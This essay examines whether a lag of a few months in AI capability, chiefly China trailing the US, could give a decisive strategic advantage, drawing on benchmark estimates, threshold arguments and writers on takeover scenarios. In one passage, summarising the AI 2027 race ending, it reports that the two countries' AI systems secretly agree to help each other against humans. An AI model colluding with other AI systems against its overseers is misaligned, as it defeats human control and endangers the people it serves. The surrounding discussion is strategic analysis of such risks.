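# Whether a small deficit in AI capability can be strategically decisive

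## What it would mean for a small deficit to be decisive

US companies make the most capable artificial intelligence models, and the best Chinese models trail them by some months. Analysts disagree about how much those months matter in a contest between states. A country whose best models are half a year behind might get the same results half a year later, or it might lose something permanently. In the first case, it is like a country that electrifies its factories a little late, which loses some output in the meantime and then has electric factories. In the second, the leader uses the six months to do something the follower can't later undo or match, such as attacking the follower's computer networks or speeding up its own research.

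People who expect the second case usually argue that certain capabilities have a threshold, below which they are of little use and above which they are of great use. A small improvement in a model could then take a country from almost none of the benefit to almost all of it. Others reply that a small deficit brings only a small disadvantage, or that the answer varies by task. The argument matters most for AI systems that do AI research, cyber offence, and military planning with autonomous weapons.

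### Why chip export controls raise the question

The United States restricts the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, the controls have put China at "a large and growing deficit in computing power". But computing power is only an input, and the effect on China's models looks much milder. In the Council on Foreign Relations' July interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), senior fellow Chris McGuire estimated that China was 6 to 8 months behind and not falling further back.

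McGuire also described how Chinese companies hold that position. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation lets a follower skip some, but not all, of the expensive training process. McGuire therefore proposes cutting Chinese developers off from American computing power, which would make the work they cannot copy much harder.

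Someone could accept all of McGuire's facts and still reject the remedy, because the policy's value depends on how many months it adds to a rival's lag and how much those months matter. The observed lag is not a measure of how many months the controls added, since without them China might be two months behind, level, or still six months behind for other reasons. The argument about thresholds concerns how much the months matter. If a lag of six or eight months does a rival little harm, adding a month or two achieves very little, but the same addition may matter a great deal if a few months can shut the rival out of a whole class of outcomes.

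The controls also reach only some of what goes into a Chinese model. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes homegrown capabilities, which come from domestic chips, talent and data, from those derived from the US through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the help that American models give Chinese researchers. It considers how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A follower that advances mainly by copying would presumably slow as it approached a leader that had paused, whereas one that advances by its own means would overtake it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) leans towards the copying account, having found in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

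### Lag and deficit

The *lag* is the time, in months, by which one side's best models trail the other's. The *deficit* is the difference in capability between the two sides at a given moment, as measured by tests.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, has published figures for both. It gives many models the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and then fits a statistical model from the theory of school examinations, item response theory. Each AI model *i* gets a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

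p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when capability and difficulty match. CAISI stretches the resulting scale so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task.

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, a score of 800. The formula implies that with this 460-point deficit, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about fourteen times DeepSeek V4's. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. To measure the lag, CAISI looked for when the American frontier, meaning the most capable models existing at a given date, had matched DeepSeek V4. The closest match was GPT-5, which was about 8 months older.

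Whether 460 points is a "small" deficit depends heavily on the task. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 both solved 96% of a set of high-school mathematics competition problems, but the gap can only be small when both models score near the maximum. On PortBench, a non-public test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 44%.

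This is a reason for caution about the very low percentages in the press. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, from Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated 6% for June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. Each figure is a deficit on a particular scale, and converting it into months requires knowing how fast the leader moves along that scale.

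The research group Epoch AI has measured how fast the frontier rises on its own index, which combines many benchmarks by a method similar to CAISI's. It finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a deficit of 7 points would amount to half a year. The rate is not constant, though. Since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and most of which are now Chinese) have trailed closed models by 8 points on average but by only four months, which implies a pace nearer 24 points a year. When the frontier rises faster, a lag of the same number of months corresponds to a larger deficit in points.

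### How large the lag is now

Three more sources estimate the gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI compared the two countries' leading models from 2023 to the end of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that Chinese model, released in June 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, placed Kimi K3 on two indexes within days of the model's release.

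| Estimate | Chinese models | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to December 2025 | Best available since 2023 | Epoch's index | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 benchmarks, some non-public | about 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's benchmarks | about 6 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Epoch's index, preliminary score | 4.4 to 5.3 |
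| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models about 2 months old. CAISI found a lag of 8 months using benchmarks it had committed to before seeing any results. Some of those benchmarks were not public, so developers had less chance to train towards them. Moonshot similarly reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, and scaling01 points out that none of them covered cyber skills or long documents and that 24 tested vision or agentic work, in which a model acts through software tools. The Artificial Analysis index also gives 58% of its weight to agentic work and short coding problems. For general capability, the broader measures deserve more trust.

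Later estimates still differ. In September a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might reach nine months, with export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures. For cyber skills alone, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of 4 to 7 months. Six months is a reasonable central estimate for publicly released models, give or take perhaps two or three months.

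Even if they are correct, the lags in the table may be the wrong measure. They are all backward-looking, giving the age of the American model that the Chinese one now equals. A state that wants to know how long it will have a capability to itself needs the forward-looking lag, the time until the follower reaches what the leader has today. The two are equal if both sides advance steadily at the same rate, but the forward-looking lag is longer if the leader has just made a large advance. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would equal Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, in March 2027, 11 months later (90% band 8.7 to 14.4 months). That is about twice the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3 on the same index. Separate trend lines for the two fastest Chinese companies shorten the estimate to a little under nine months. All these projections are extrapolated from few points.

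Release dates can also understate a lead. Anthropic's staff apparently had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the launch, and a government with access to a company's unreleased models would be further ahead than public comparisons show. The lag also varies by capability. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, expects different Chinese companies to overtake American ones in different fields, as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has arguably done in video generation. The relevant lag for a threshold is therefore the lag in the capability that the threshold concerns.

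### Jumps in skill, jumps in results, and lines on paper

The word "threshold" has at least three uses in this debate, and only two of them concern anything that could shut a follower out.

An *ability threshold* is a point in training or scale at which a model's underlying skill jumps, so that a somewhat larger or longer-trained model can do a kind of work its predecessor could not do at all. An *outcome threshold* is a level of skill above which a goal goes from rarely to reliably achieved, even if the skill itself grows smoothly. For example, when a long task fails if any single step fails, gradual improvement at each step can take a model from rarely finishing the task to reliably finishing it.

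A jump in skill can be harder to forecast than a jump in outcome alone, because a follower's past scores may give no indication of how far it is from the next jump or how soon it will get there. If skill improves smoothly and only the outcome jumps, an observer who knows the level of skill required could in principle predict when the jump will happen by extrapolating the trend in skill.

Companies and regulators use the word differently again. They draw lines on a graded scale, and a model that crosses a line triggers extra tests or safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, has compared its members' lines for cyber risk. Amazon's line is where a model gives material help to a moderately skilled person, with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, in finding valuable new software flaws and automating attacks on them. Meta's first line is where an AI system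 can break into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. A model that gives the first kind of help but cannot break into such a network by itself is over Amazon's line and under Meta's, because the companies chose different points at which to take more care. Crossing a line therefore need not mark a sudden jump in the model's capability or in what an attacker could achieve with it.

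The lines companies draw between capability levels do not necessarily mark real discontinuities. The Forum describes fully automated attacks as a "critical capability leap", but it offers this as the consensus of its members, without measurements of success on either side of the supposed leap. It also grants that developers must judge what counts as "significant" help, and that several of them set tiers so as to act well before a risk becomes intolerable. Tiers set early for this reason are a poor guide to where the danger begins. So are lines based on training computation, which rises continuously and which the Forum regards as an imperfect proxy for risk. If a company announces that its new model has reached a "high" or "critical" level and a rival's has not, it does not follow that the rival lacks anything decisive.

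### Sharp, graded and decisive

Whether a real threshold could shut out a follower depends on its *width*, which is the amount of capability, or months of progress, needed to go from 10% to 90% success at the goal. A threshold is *sharp* if its width is smaller than the gap between the rivals, and *graded* if its width is larger.

If the follower lags by six months and a goal's threshold is two months wide, there will be a period of about four months in which the leader succeeds more than nine times in ten and the follower less than one time in ten. If the threshold is eighteen months wide, no such period occurs, because by the time the leader reaches 90% the follower already succeeds more often than not. By this definition, whether a threshold is sharp depends on both its width and the lag between the two rivals. The dispute over benchmarks matters for strategy because a threshold five months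 wide is sharp if DeepSeek V4 was 8 months behind, as CAISI found, and graded if it was 2 months behind, as DeepSeek's own tests imply.

A sharp threshold gives the leader only a temporary monopoly. To gain a lasting benefit, the leader must use the capability to achieve a result before the follower catches up, and it first needs time to test the capability, build or adapt equipment, and persuade officials to act. The *usable window* is the part of the lag that remains after this preparation. If a navy needs five months to put a new planning system into service and its rival is six months behind, the window is one month. If the navy needs seven months, it has no usable window, even if the threshold is sharp.

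The leader's possible gains during the window also vary enormously, and "decisive" is often used loosely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses *decisive strategic advantage* to mean an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. The leader would have to overcome or neutralise every rival's means of resistance, including nuclear weapons, and keep those rivals from recovering. A state could gain much less and still have reason to care about a lag of months. It might win a single military or cyber campaign, after which the loser repairs its networks, changes its tactics and catches up. Or it might gain a lasting economic lead because customers, revenue and skilled people gather around whoever was first.

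Evidence for one of these results does not carry over to the others. In the economic case, a lead in capability may not even be the main factor. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that American firms are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance. Wu (2026), in *Are the US’ AI models better than China’s?*, argues that China is wearing down the profits of premium AI with models that are cheap enough and good enough for mass use. A follower in that position could gain markets while still behind on every test. In a cyber campaign, by contrast, a model that is not quite good enough to get into a network fails, however cheap it is.

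## The case that a lead of months could decide the contest

People who think that a lead of months could be decisive offer several versions of one argument, and most of them leave part of it unstated. In full, it has four premises:

1. Some AI capability either speeds up further progress or defeats an opponent's defences outright.
2. One side reaches that capability before the other.
3. That side can act on it before the other catches up.
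4. What it gains lasts after the other has caught up.

The third premise requires a usable window. Without the fourth, the leader wins something that the follower later takes back.

The first premise can support the conclusion in two ways. A capability might speed up progress, so that a small deficit grows into a large one before it becomes decisive. Or it might defeat a defence outright, as a reliable way of finding missile submarines might, in which case the small deficit could be decisive by itself. An objection to one argument doesn't refute the other, so it matters which one an author uses.

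### How the same lag comes to cover more progress

Nick Bostrom made this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), whose title refers to AI far more capable than the best humans at almost everything. According to a reader's 2020 summary of the relevant chapter, he held that a project that reached strong superintelligence months before anyone else would have a decisive strategic advantage. It might have time to stop every rival project and become a "singleton", a single power in lasting control of the world.

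Whether a lead of months is decisive depends largely on how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes. *Superintelligence 6*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives his three cases: a fast takeoff of minutes to days, a moderate one of months or years, and a slow one of decades or centuries. In a fast takeoff, a project a few months ahead finishes before its rival starts, whereas in a slow one the rivals go through the change together and a few months hardly matter. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the rest of the world, but short of that he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

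Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that a slower change would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) restates the argument before correcting it. He imagines AI development as a repeat of the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. During the industrial era, he thinks, a technological lead of 30 years over everyone else would have let one power dominate the world. At those speeds, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months. The 30-year figure is a historical judgement that is hard to check, because no country of that era got that far ahead of all the others.

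The conversion behind this is simple. If both sides move faster and the lag stays the same, the deficit grows in proportion:

deficit (in months of progress at today's pace) = lag × speed-up.

Epoch AI put the average lag of Chinese models at 7 months. If AI progress became five times faster, a 7-month lag would equal 35 months of progress at today's pace. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, so the deficit would grow from about 8 points to about 41.

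The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a roughly fivefold speed-up in AI progress at OpenBrain, a fictional American company with a Chinese rival, DeepCent. By June 2027, OpenBrain's AI systems have made its algorithmic progress ten times faster, while its computing power grows at the ordinary rate. Each normally accounts for about half of AI progress, so overall progress is about 5.5 times as fast as normal, which the scenario gives as about 5.

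Faster progress also shortens the calendar time needed to cross a threshold. A threshold that takes 18 months to cross at today's pace is graded for rivals 7 months apart, because the follower starts crossing before the leader finishes. At five times the pace, the leader finishes in 3.6 months, before the follower starts, so the same threshold is sharp. But the leader still has only 7 months before the follower arrives, and its army and officials may work no faster than before.

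This assumes that the lag stays at 7 months while the pace rises. In his 2021 review, Kokotajlo calls that assumption his "big mistake". He had confused a lead measured in ideas, which the leader can hoard, with a lead measured in time. He gives the example of two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars at once, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

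In the example of the 7-month lag, if each country speeds up only when its own models reach a certain level, the leader begins to move five times faster while the follower continues at the old pace for another 7 months. Measured in months of progress at today's pace, the deficit grows by four every month, from 7 to 35, and stops growing once the follower speeds up too. After three months it is 19, so the leader has the full 35 only when the follower is about to accelerate. If whatever speeds up the leader reaches both countries at the same time, the deficit stays at 7 months of progress at today's pace, which the follower then covers in about six weeks.

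Chinese companies that distil American models, or use them in their own research, are closer to the second case. A leader that keeps its best models to itself, as OpenBrain does, moves towards the first. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong because leads shorten automatically as general progress speeds up. He withdrew the step about keeping the lead but stood by the others. He still thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He also quoted Christiano as agreeing that a major power, unlike a company, might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would tend to take less time as progress accelerated.

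### Leads that grow before they decide anything

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, builds most of his case on this kind of growth. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), he compares the effect of superintelligence with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, and Iraq lost at least 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of "a year or two or three" could be as decisive as the coalition's.

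On those numbers, the leader would need to be two to three years ahead. If military technology advanced at ten times its usual pace, that lead would equal the 20 to 30 years that separated the coalition from Iraq in the Gulf War, but a 7-month lead would equal less than six years. For 7 months to match the Gulf War gap, military technology would have to advance at 34 to 51 times its usual pace. The leader would also have to manufacture the new weapons, since the coalition's advantage lay in equipment its troops already had.

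Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more guarded claim, about access to chips, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He thought that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would require millions of chips, and that if China could not get them, the United States and its allies would have such AI to themselves, at least for a time. Because AI can help to build better AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He called this a possibility and said it was unclear whether such a world would last. He also judged DeepSeek-V3, released about a month earlier, to be close in performance to American models 7 to 10 months older, but he did not call that lag decisive.

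Amodei also thought that even if the two countries had equally good AI, China might take a commanding lead by putting more talent, money and attention into military uses. If he is right, how a country uses its models can outweigh a difference in their quality, which makes a deficit of a few months look less important.

In *2028* (2026), Anthropic says it wants the United States and its allies to lead China in AI by 12 to 24 months. It expects a lead in computing power to compound, since more computing power allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and AI increasingly does this research itself. In its favourable scenario, China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In its unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are "only a few months behind", which Anthropic treats as neck-and-neck. In that scenario, China adopts AI faster, and democracies have no security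 advantage from having developed it first. By this account, the present lead is too small to protect anyone and would have to roughly double. Anthropic also denies that there is a point after which one side has won for good. The company competes with the Chinese firms whose access to chips it wants to restrict, so it also has a commercial interest in the policy.

*AI 2027* shows how a deficit in capability might grow even while the lag in time shrinks. In its scenario, the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind its American rival OpenBrain in mid-2026, when AI is making OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster. By August 2027, DeepCent has stolen one of OpenBrain's models and is only two months behind, but AI now multiplies the speed of algorithmic research by 10 in China and by 25 in America. If algorithms supply half of AI progress and ordinary growth in computing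 power supplies the other half, the six-month lag in 2026 equals about 7.5 months of progress at the ordinary pace. The two-month lag in 2027 equals 11 months of such progress if measured at DeepCent's speed, and more at OpenBrain's. The Chinese leaders in the scenario conclude that small differences in AI will mean "critical gaps in military capability tomorrow". These multipliers are forecasts, and *AI 2027* allows that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than it describes.

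### Capabilities that might be decisive by themselves

Aschenbrenner writes that if AI improves itself rapidly enough, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The side ahead might not need to deploy its first superhuman systems widely. He suggests that these systems could shut down an opponent's armed forces by hacking, direct small drone swarms against its leaders, or design biological weapons.

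He also expects superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrence, with sensors that find the quietest submarines, tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and interceptors from robot factories. But he predicts such complete dominance from "a couple years of lead", and the drones and factories would take time to build. Hacking needs the least new equipment, so his claim about months depends heavily on how much a superhuman hacker could do against forces that have prepared for cyberattack.

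This version of the argument often uses a comparison with nuclear weapons. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that superintelligence, if possible, would be a decisive strategic advantage "in the same sense as nukes". Whoever had it first would have a strong incentive to use it, perhaps to bring about bloodless regime change, and a rival that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first. Alexander acknowledges that the historical case is awkward for the argument, because the United States had the bomb before the Soviet Union and chose not to use it to win the Cold War in advance.

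Alexander had earlier been more doubtful about sudden leads. His Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* describes someone who goes to sleep with China six months ahead and wakes to find it has fusion power and starships. Alexander was "pretty skeptical" of such scenarios because computing power often limits AI progress. *AI 2027* also treats computing power as a limit. In its scenario, 300,000 copies of OpenBrain's best model are thinking at about 50 times human speed by September 2027, but algorithmic progress is only about 50 times faster than it would be without AI.

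Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Mythos Preview, the Chinese government would have been the first to have a system that finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together by itself. It could have used the system to get further into critical American infrastructure. That would have been serious, but Anthropic does not suggest it would have settled the contest. An American company was first instead, and the use Anthropic describes was defensive. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025.

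Each of these authors thinks the outcome of a contest between states depends on a capability or a rate of progress that they expected to come later. None of them thinks today's deficit would decide such a contest at today's pace of progress.

### What the authors assert and what they leave out

| Text | 1. The capability | 2. The leader is first | 3. It can act in time | 4. The gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
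| Bostrom (2014) | Superintelligence | Depends on speed of takeoff | Asserted as possible | Asserted |
| Kokotajlo (2019) | Faster progress | Argued, then partly withdrawn | Implicit | Implicit |
| Situational Awareness (2024) | Both routes | If the US prevents theft | Asserted | Asserted |
| Amodei (2025) | Faster progress | If chip controls hold | Implicit | Possible |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Both routes | Asserted | Chinese leaders fear it | Not in the race ending |
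| Anthropic (2026) | Both routes | If policy tightens | Asserted | Growing lead, no final victory |

Proponents acknowledge fairly openly that the second premise is conditional. Aschenbrenner expects China to steal the key algorithms, or a finished model, unless American companies improve their security. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains why *AI 2027* kept China only 3 to 6 months behind although America has about five times the computing power. The lead depends on how much of its computing power each country concentrates in one project. Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%, but China could catch up or even lead if it pooled its chips better than the United States.

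The sources give much less support for the idea that a leader could use its advantage before rivals caught up. Anthropic says a government can field a new capability in autonomous targeting or swarm coordination "in weeks, not years", but it cites no armed force that has done so. In *AI 2027*, bureaucracy and procurement slow the US Defense Department's integration of OpenBrain's systems. Safety work could also use up the lead. Aschenbrenner imagines a six-month delay during an intelligence explosion to make the systems safe, and he says a two-month lead would leave no margin for this. A leader six or seven months ahead would use up almost all of its lead if it delayed that long.

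The fourth premise gets the least argument. Kokotajlo's definition covers only the ability to dominate the world, and he notes that a leader might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail. In a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz observes that advocates of racing mostly recommend getting powerful AI first and do not say how the United States would then use its advantage. He names as a partial exception an earlier essay by Amodei, which proposes that a coalition of democracies combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support it. Mateusz also points out that great superiority does not guarantee control, since the United States failed in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far stronger than its opponents.

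Even in *AI 2027*, the lead brings no lasting victory in one of the two endings. In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind in November 2027, and China's leader, who believes the United States could soon bring down his government, offers large concessions in return for a pause. The Americans refuse. By 2029 both countries are full of new weapons, and their AI systems have secretly agreed to help each other against the humans.

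In July 2025 the authors added a year and a half to their median timeline for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. Kokotajlo's advice to governments is now about delay. In 2026 he discussed with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a plan called "AI 2040", in which the United States and China are highly transparent about AI research so that neither feels compelled to race to superintelligence. By the reasoning in his 2021 review, this transparency would probably also shorten the leader's lead, because ideas that both sides can see help both move faster.

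## The case that small deficits stay small, and the view that it depends on the task

Critics of this argument mostly accept that a large enough lead in AI would let one state dominate another. They doubt that a lead of months would be enough, because they expect each improvement to bring a modest advantage that rivals soon match. A third group agrees with the critics about most uses of AI but thinks a lead of months could be decisive in a few.

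### Level 30 against level 15

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives the clearest version of the gradual view. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI agents at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. It numbers levels of AI capability, with today's best models at level 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that there may be no level N at which AI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over every rival with weaker AI, including one at level N − 1. Advocates of racing seem to assume that such a level exists. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 even though no single step between those levels is decisive.

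Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think a gap of fifteen levels would be hard to open. If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up. The follower can also distil the leader's models, and rivals might steal them or sabotage the leader's data centres. They don't consider these arguments conclusive, since better algorithms might let a leader escape the diminishing returns.

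On the ladder, a single decisive step is possible but not guaranteed. Suppose that level 30 beats level 15. The advantage might grow with the distance between the rivals, so that a one-level lead is worth little anywhere on the ladder. Or level 22 might bring a reliable way to disable an opponent's command networks, in which case level 22 would also beat level 21. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence about the levels in between.

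The levels also have no units. If a level is a week of progress, a country seven months behind trails by 30 levels, but if it is a year, the gap is less than one level. So we can't apply the claim that no single step is decisive to a seven-month lag without knowing how many steps that lag contains.

Small steps can also add up, if the leader takes them faster than the follower does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, has a simple equation for the deficit G:

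dG/dt = ν − a − δG.

Here ν is the leader's pace, a is the progress the follower makes through its own research, and δ is the share of the deficit the follower closes each month through diffusion, for instance by copying. The deficit settles at G* = (ν − a)/δ, where the follower's total progress matches the leader's pace. The paper applies the equation to a leader that slows down, but it applies equally well to one that speeds up.

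As an invented example, suppose everything is measured in months of progress at today's pace, so that ν is 1, and that a is 0.3 and δ is 0.1. The deficit then settles at 7 months, close to the average lag Epoch AI found. If the leader becomes five times faster and the follower's own research doesn't speed up, the deficit passes 15 months in a little over two months and eventually settles at 47. It grows smoothly, without crossing any threshold, and levels off because a bigger gap leaves more to copy. The size of the deficit therefore depends heavily on how much the follower can copy. At today's pace, halving δ would double the deficit from 7 months to 14.

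Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the possibility that AI at each level quickly helps to build the next. They answer that such rapid progress would make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, and that a state that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage. This is a good reason for the leader to be careful, but it does not show that the gap would stay small. It also offers the follower little comfort, since an uncontrolled AI would endanger both countries.

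They then set out the decision to race as a table of payoffs. They lower a state's payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because dominance now looks less certain. A state that holds back while its rival races still gets 0, and each gets 1 if both race. They intend only the ranking of these numbers to be taken seriously, but even the ranking seems too favourable to racing. If a lead is less likely to bring dominance, falling behind should also do less harm. If the payoff for holding back alone rose from 0 to above 1, a state would do better to hold back even when its rival races.

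### Two conditions for a decisive military advantage

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give two conditions that would have to hold for the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive *military* advantage.

For superintelligence to give one state a decisive advantage, the gain in military capability must be extremely rapid or discontinuous. If it is gradual, other states can develop their own superintelligence and keep rough parity. Katzke and Futerman allow that gradual gains could also be decisive if one state developed the technology unimpeded, but they think this is unlikely, partly because rivals who saw the danger early could intervene.

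To be decisive, superintelligence must also defeat nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the United States might refuse to fight an all-out war with China even if it could win, because it would not risk losing a major city. A country with a lead in AI would therefore need confidence that almost no warheads would get through. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that even radically advanced AI could provide that confidence, since many Chinese, Russian and American nuclear systems are not networked and are hard to disrupt by hacking.

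These conditions are demanding, but they don't fit neatly into the gradual view. Whether a change is rapid enough depends on how far the rival lags, as does the sharpness of a threshold. And if a handful of surviving warheads is enough to deter an attack, destroying half of an opponent's arsenal achieves very little, while destroying all of it removes the deterrent. Nuclear deterrence therefore sets a very high outcome threshold, which makes dominance less likely, but a state that crossed it would gain the whole benefit at once.

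Katzke and Futerman assume the conditions are true, as advocates of racing must, and conclude that a race would then be extremely dangerous, because a rival would have reason to attack before the leader finished. The conditions apply only to overcoming a nuclear power completely, so a state could win a limited campaign, or steal a rival's secrets for a year, without meeting either.

### Slow technologies and leaky ones

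History gives the gradual view some support. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology. Such technologies keep improving, spread into many uses, and pay off fully only when other technologies change around them. Factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large productivity gains came after owners rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

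Armed forces also adopted electricity slowly. Inventors had developed the dynamo and the steam turbine generator by 1884, but the military uses of electricity were still expanding between the two world wars. In 1904, Russia became the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but it gained no lasting lead because its electrical industry was weak. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. This suggests that being first with one application matters much less than having the industry to support hundreds of them.

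Ding and Dafoe reject the idea that laggards always catch up. In their account, the slow process favours countries with a strong industrial base, and a country without one can stay behind for decades. Their work is evidence against the importance of a few months' lead in the newest models, but it also suggests that a large industrial deficit could be very serious. The analogy with electricity is limited because AI already helps to build the next AI, while electricity could not design better generators.

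In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also compare AI with electricity, and they apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. They divide the path from a new capability to its effects into four stages: developers improve the models, developers turn them into products, users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

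Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities have thresholds. They are planning an early-warning system to detect when AI agents cross them, but they regard crossing one as "necessary but not always sufficient" for an effect on the world. They are also not much troubled by AI that improves itself, because they think the main obstacles lie outside AI systems, where better technical design cannot remove them. They therefore say that neither a disappointing model nor a spectacular one should change anyone's mind about their thesis.

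The main remaining test is the speed of adoption, and the evidence on it is mixed. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls a lead of three to seven months "effectively meaningless" militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. An article in Lawfare answers Narayanan and Kapoor with a case from February 2026, when American forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in starting operations in Iran less than a day after the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, disputes the claim of slow adoption too.

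Other sceptics focus on how quickly China copies American advances. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, think the word "race" is misleading because AI development has no finish line and knowledge about how to do it leaks. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, so competitors knew what to work on. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

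A company that keeps its best model to itself gives away less than OpenAI did. Arbel and Tokson also acknowledge that some leads, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and on skills that engineers learn by practice. Frontier models run on those chips, so even if AI knowledge leaks quickly, rivals may still lack some of the hardware they need to use it.

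On self-improving AI, Arbel and Tokson argue that a durable lead would require exponential returns, which they doubt, and that competitors would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. This is a fair objection to the idea of a permanent lead, but the deficit can still grow large before the follower speeds up too, as in the example of a fivefold speed-up. A large deficit doesn't settle whether the leader could do anything irreversible in that time. Arbel and Tokson say that the only lasting way to win would be to disable the competitor permanently. They condemn this, and it is what each side fears the other might do.

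*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the same case by comparing resources. It argues that there is no durable capability gap between the United States and China, even though the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion. In Epoch AI's comparison, however, the gap has been durable, though short, with Chinese models trailing by 4 to 14 months throughout 2023 to 2025.

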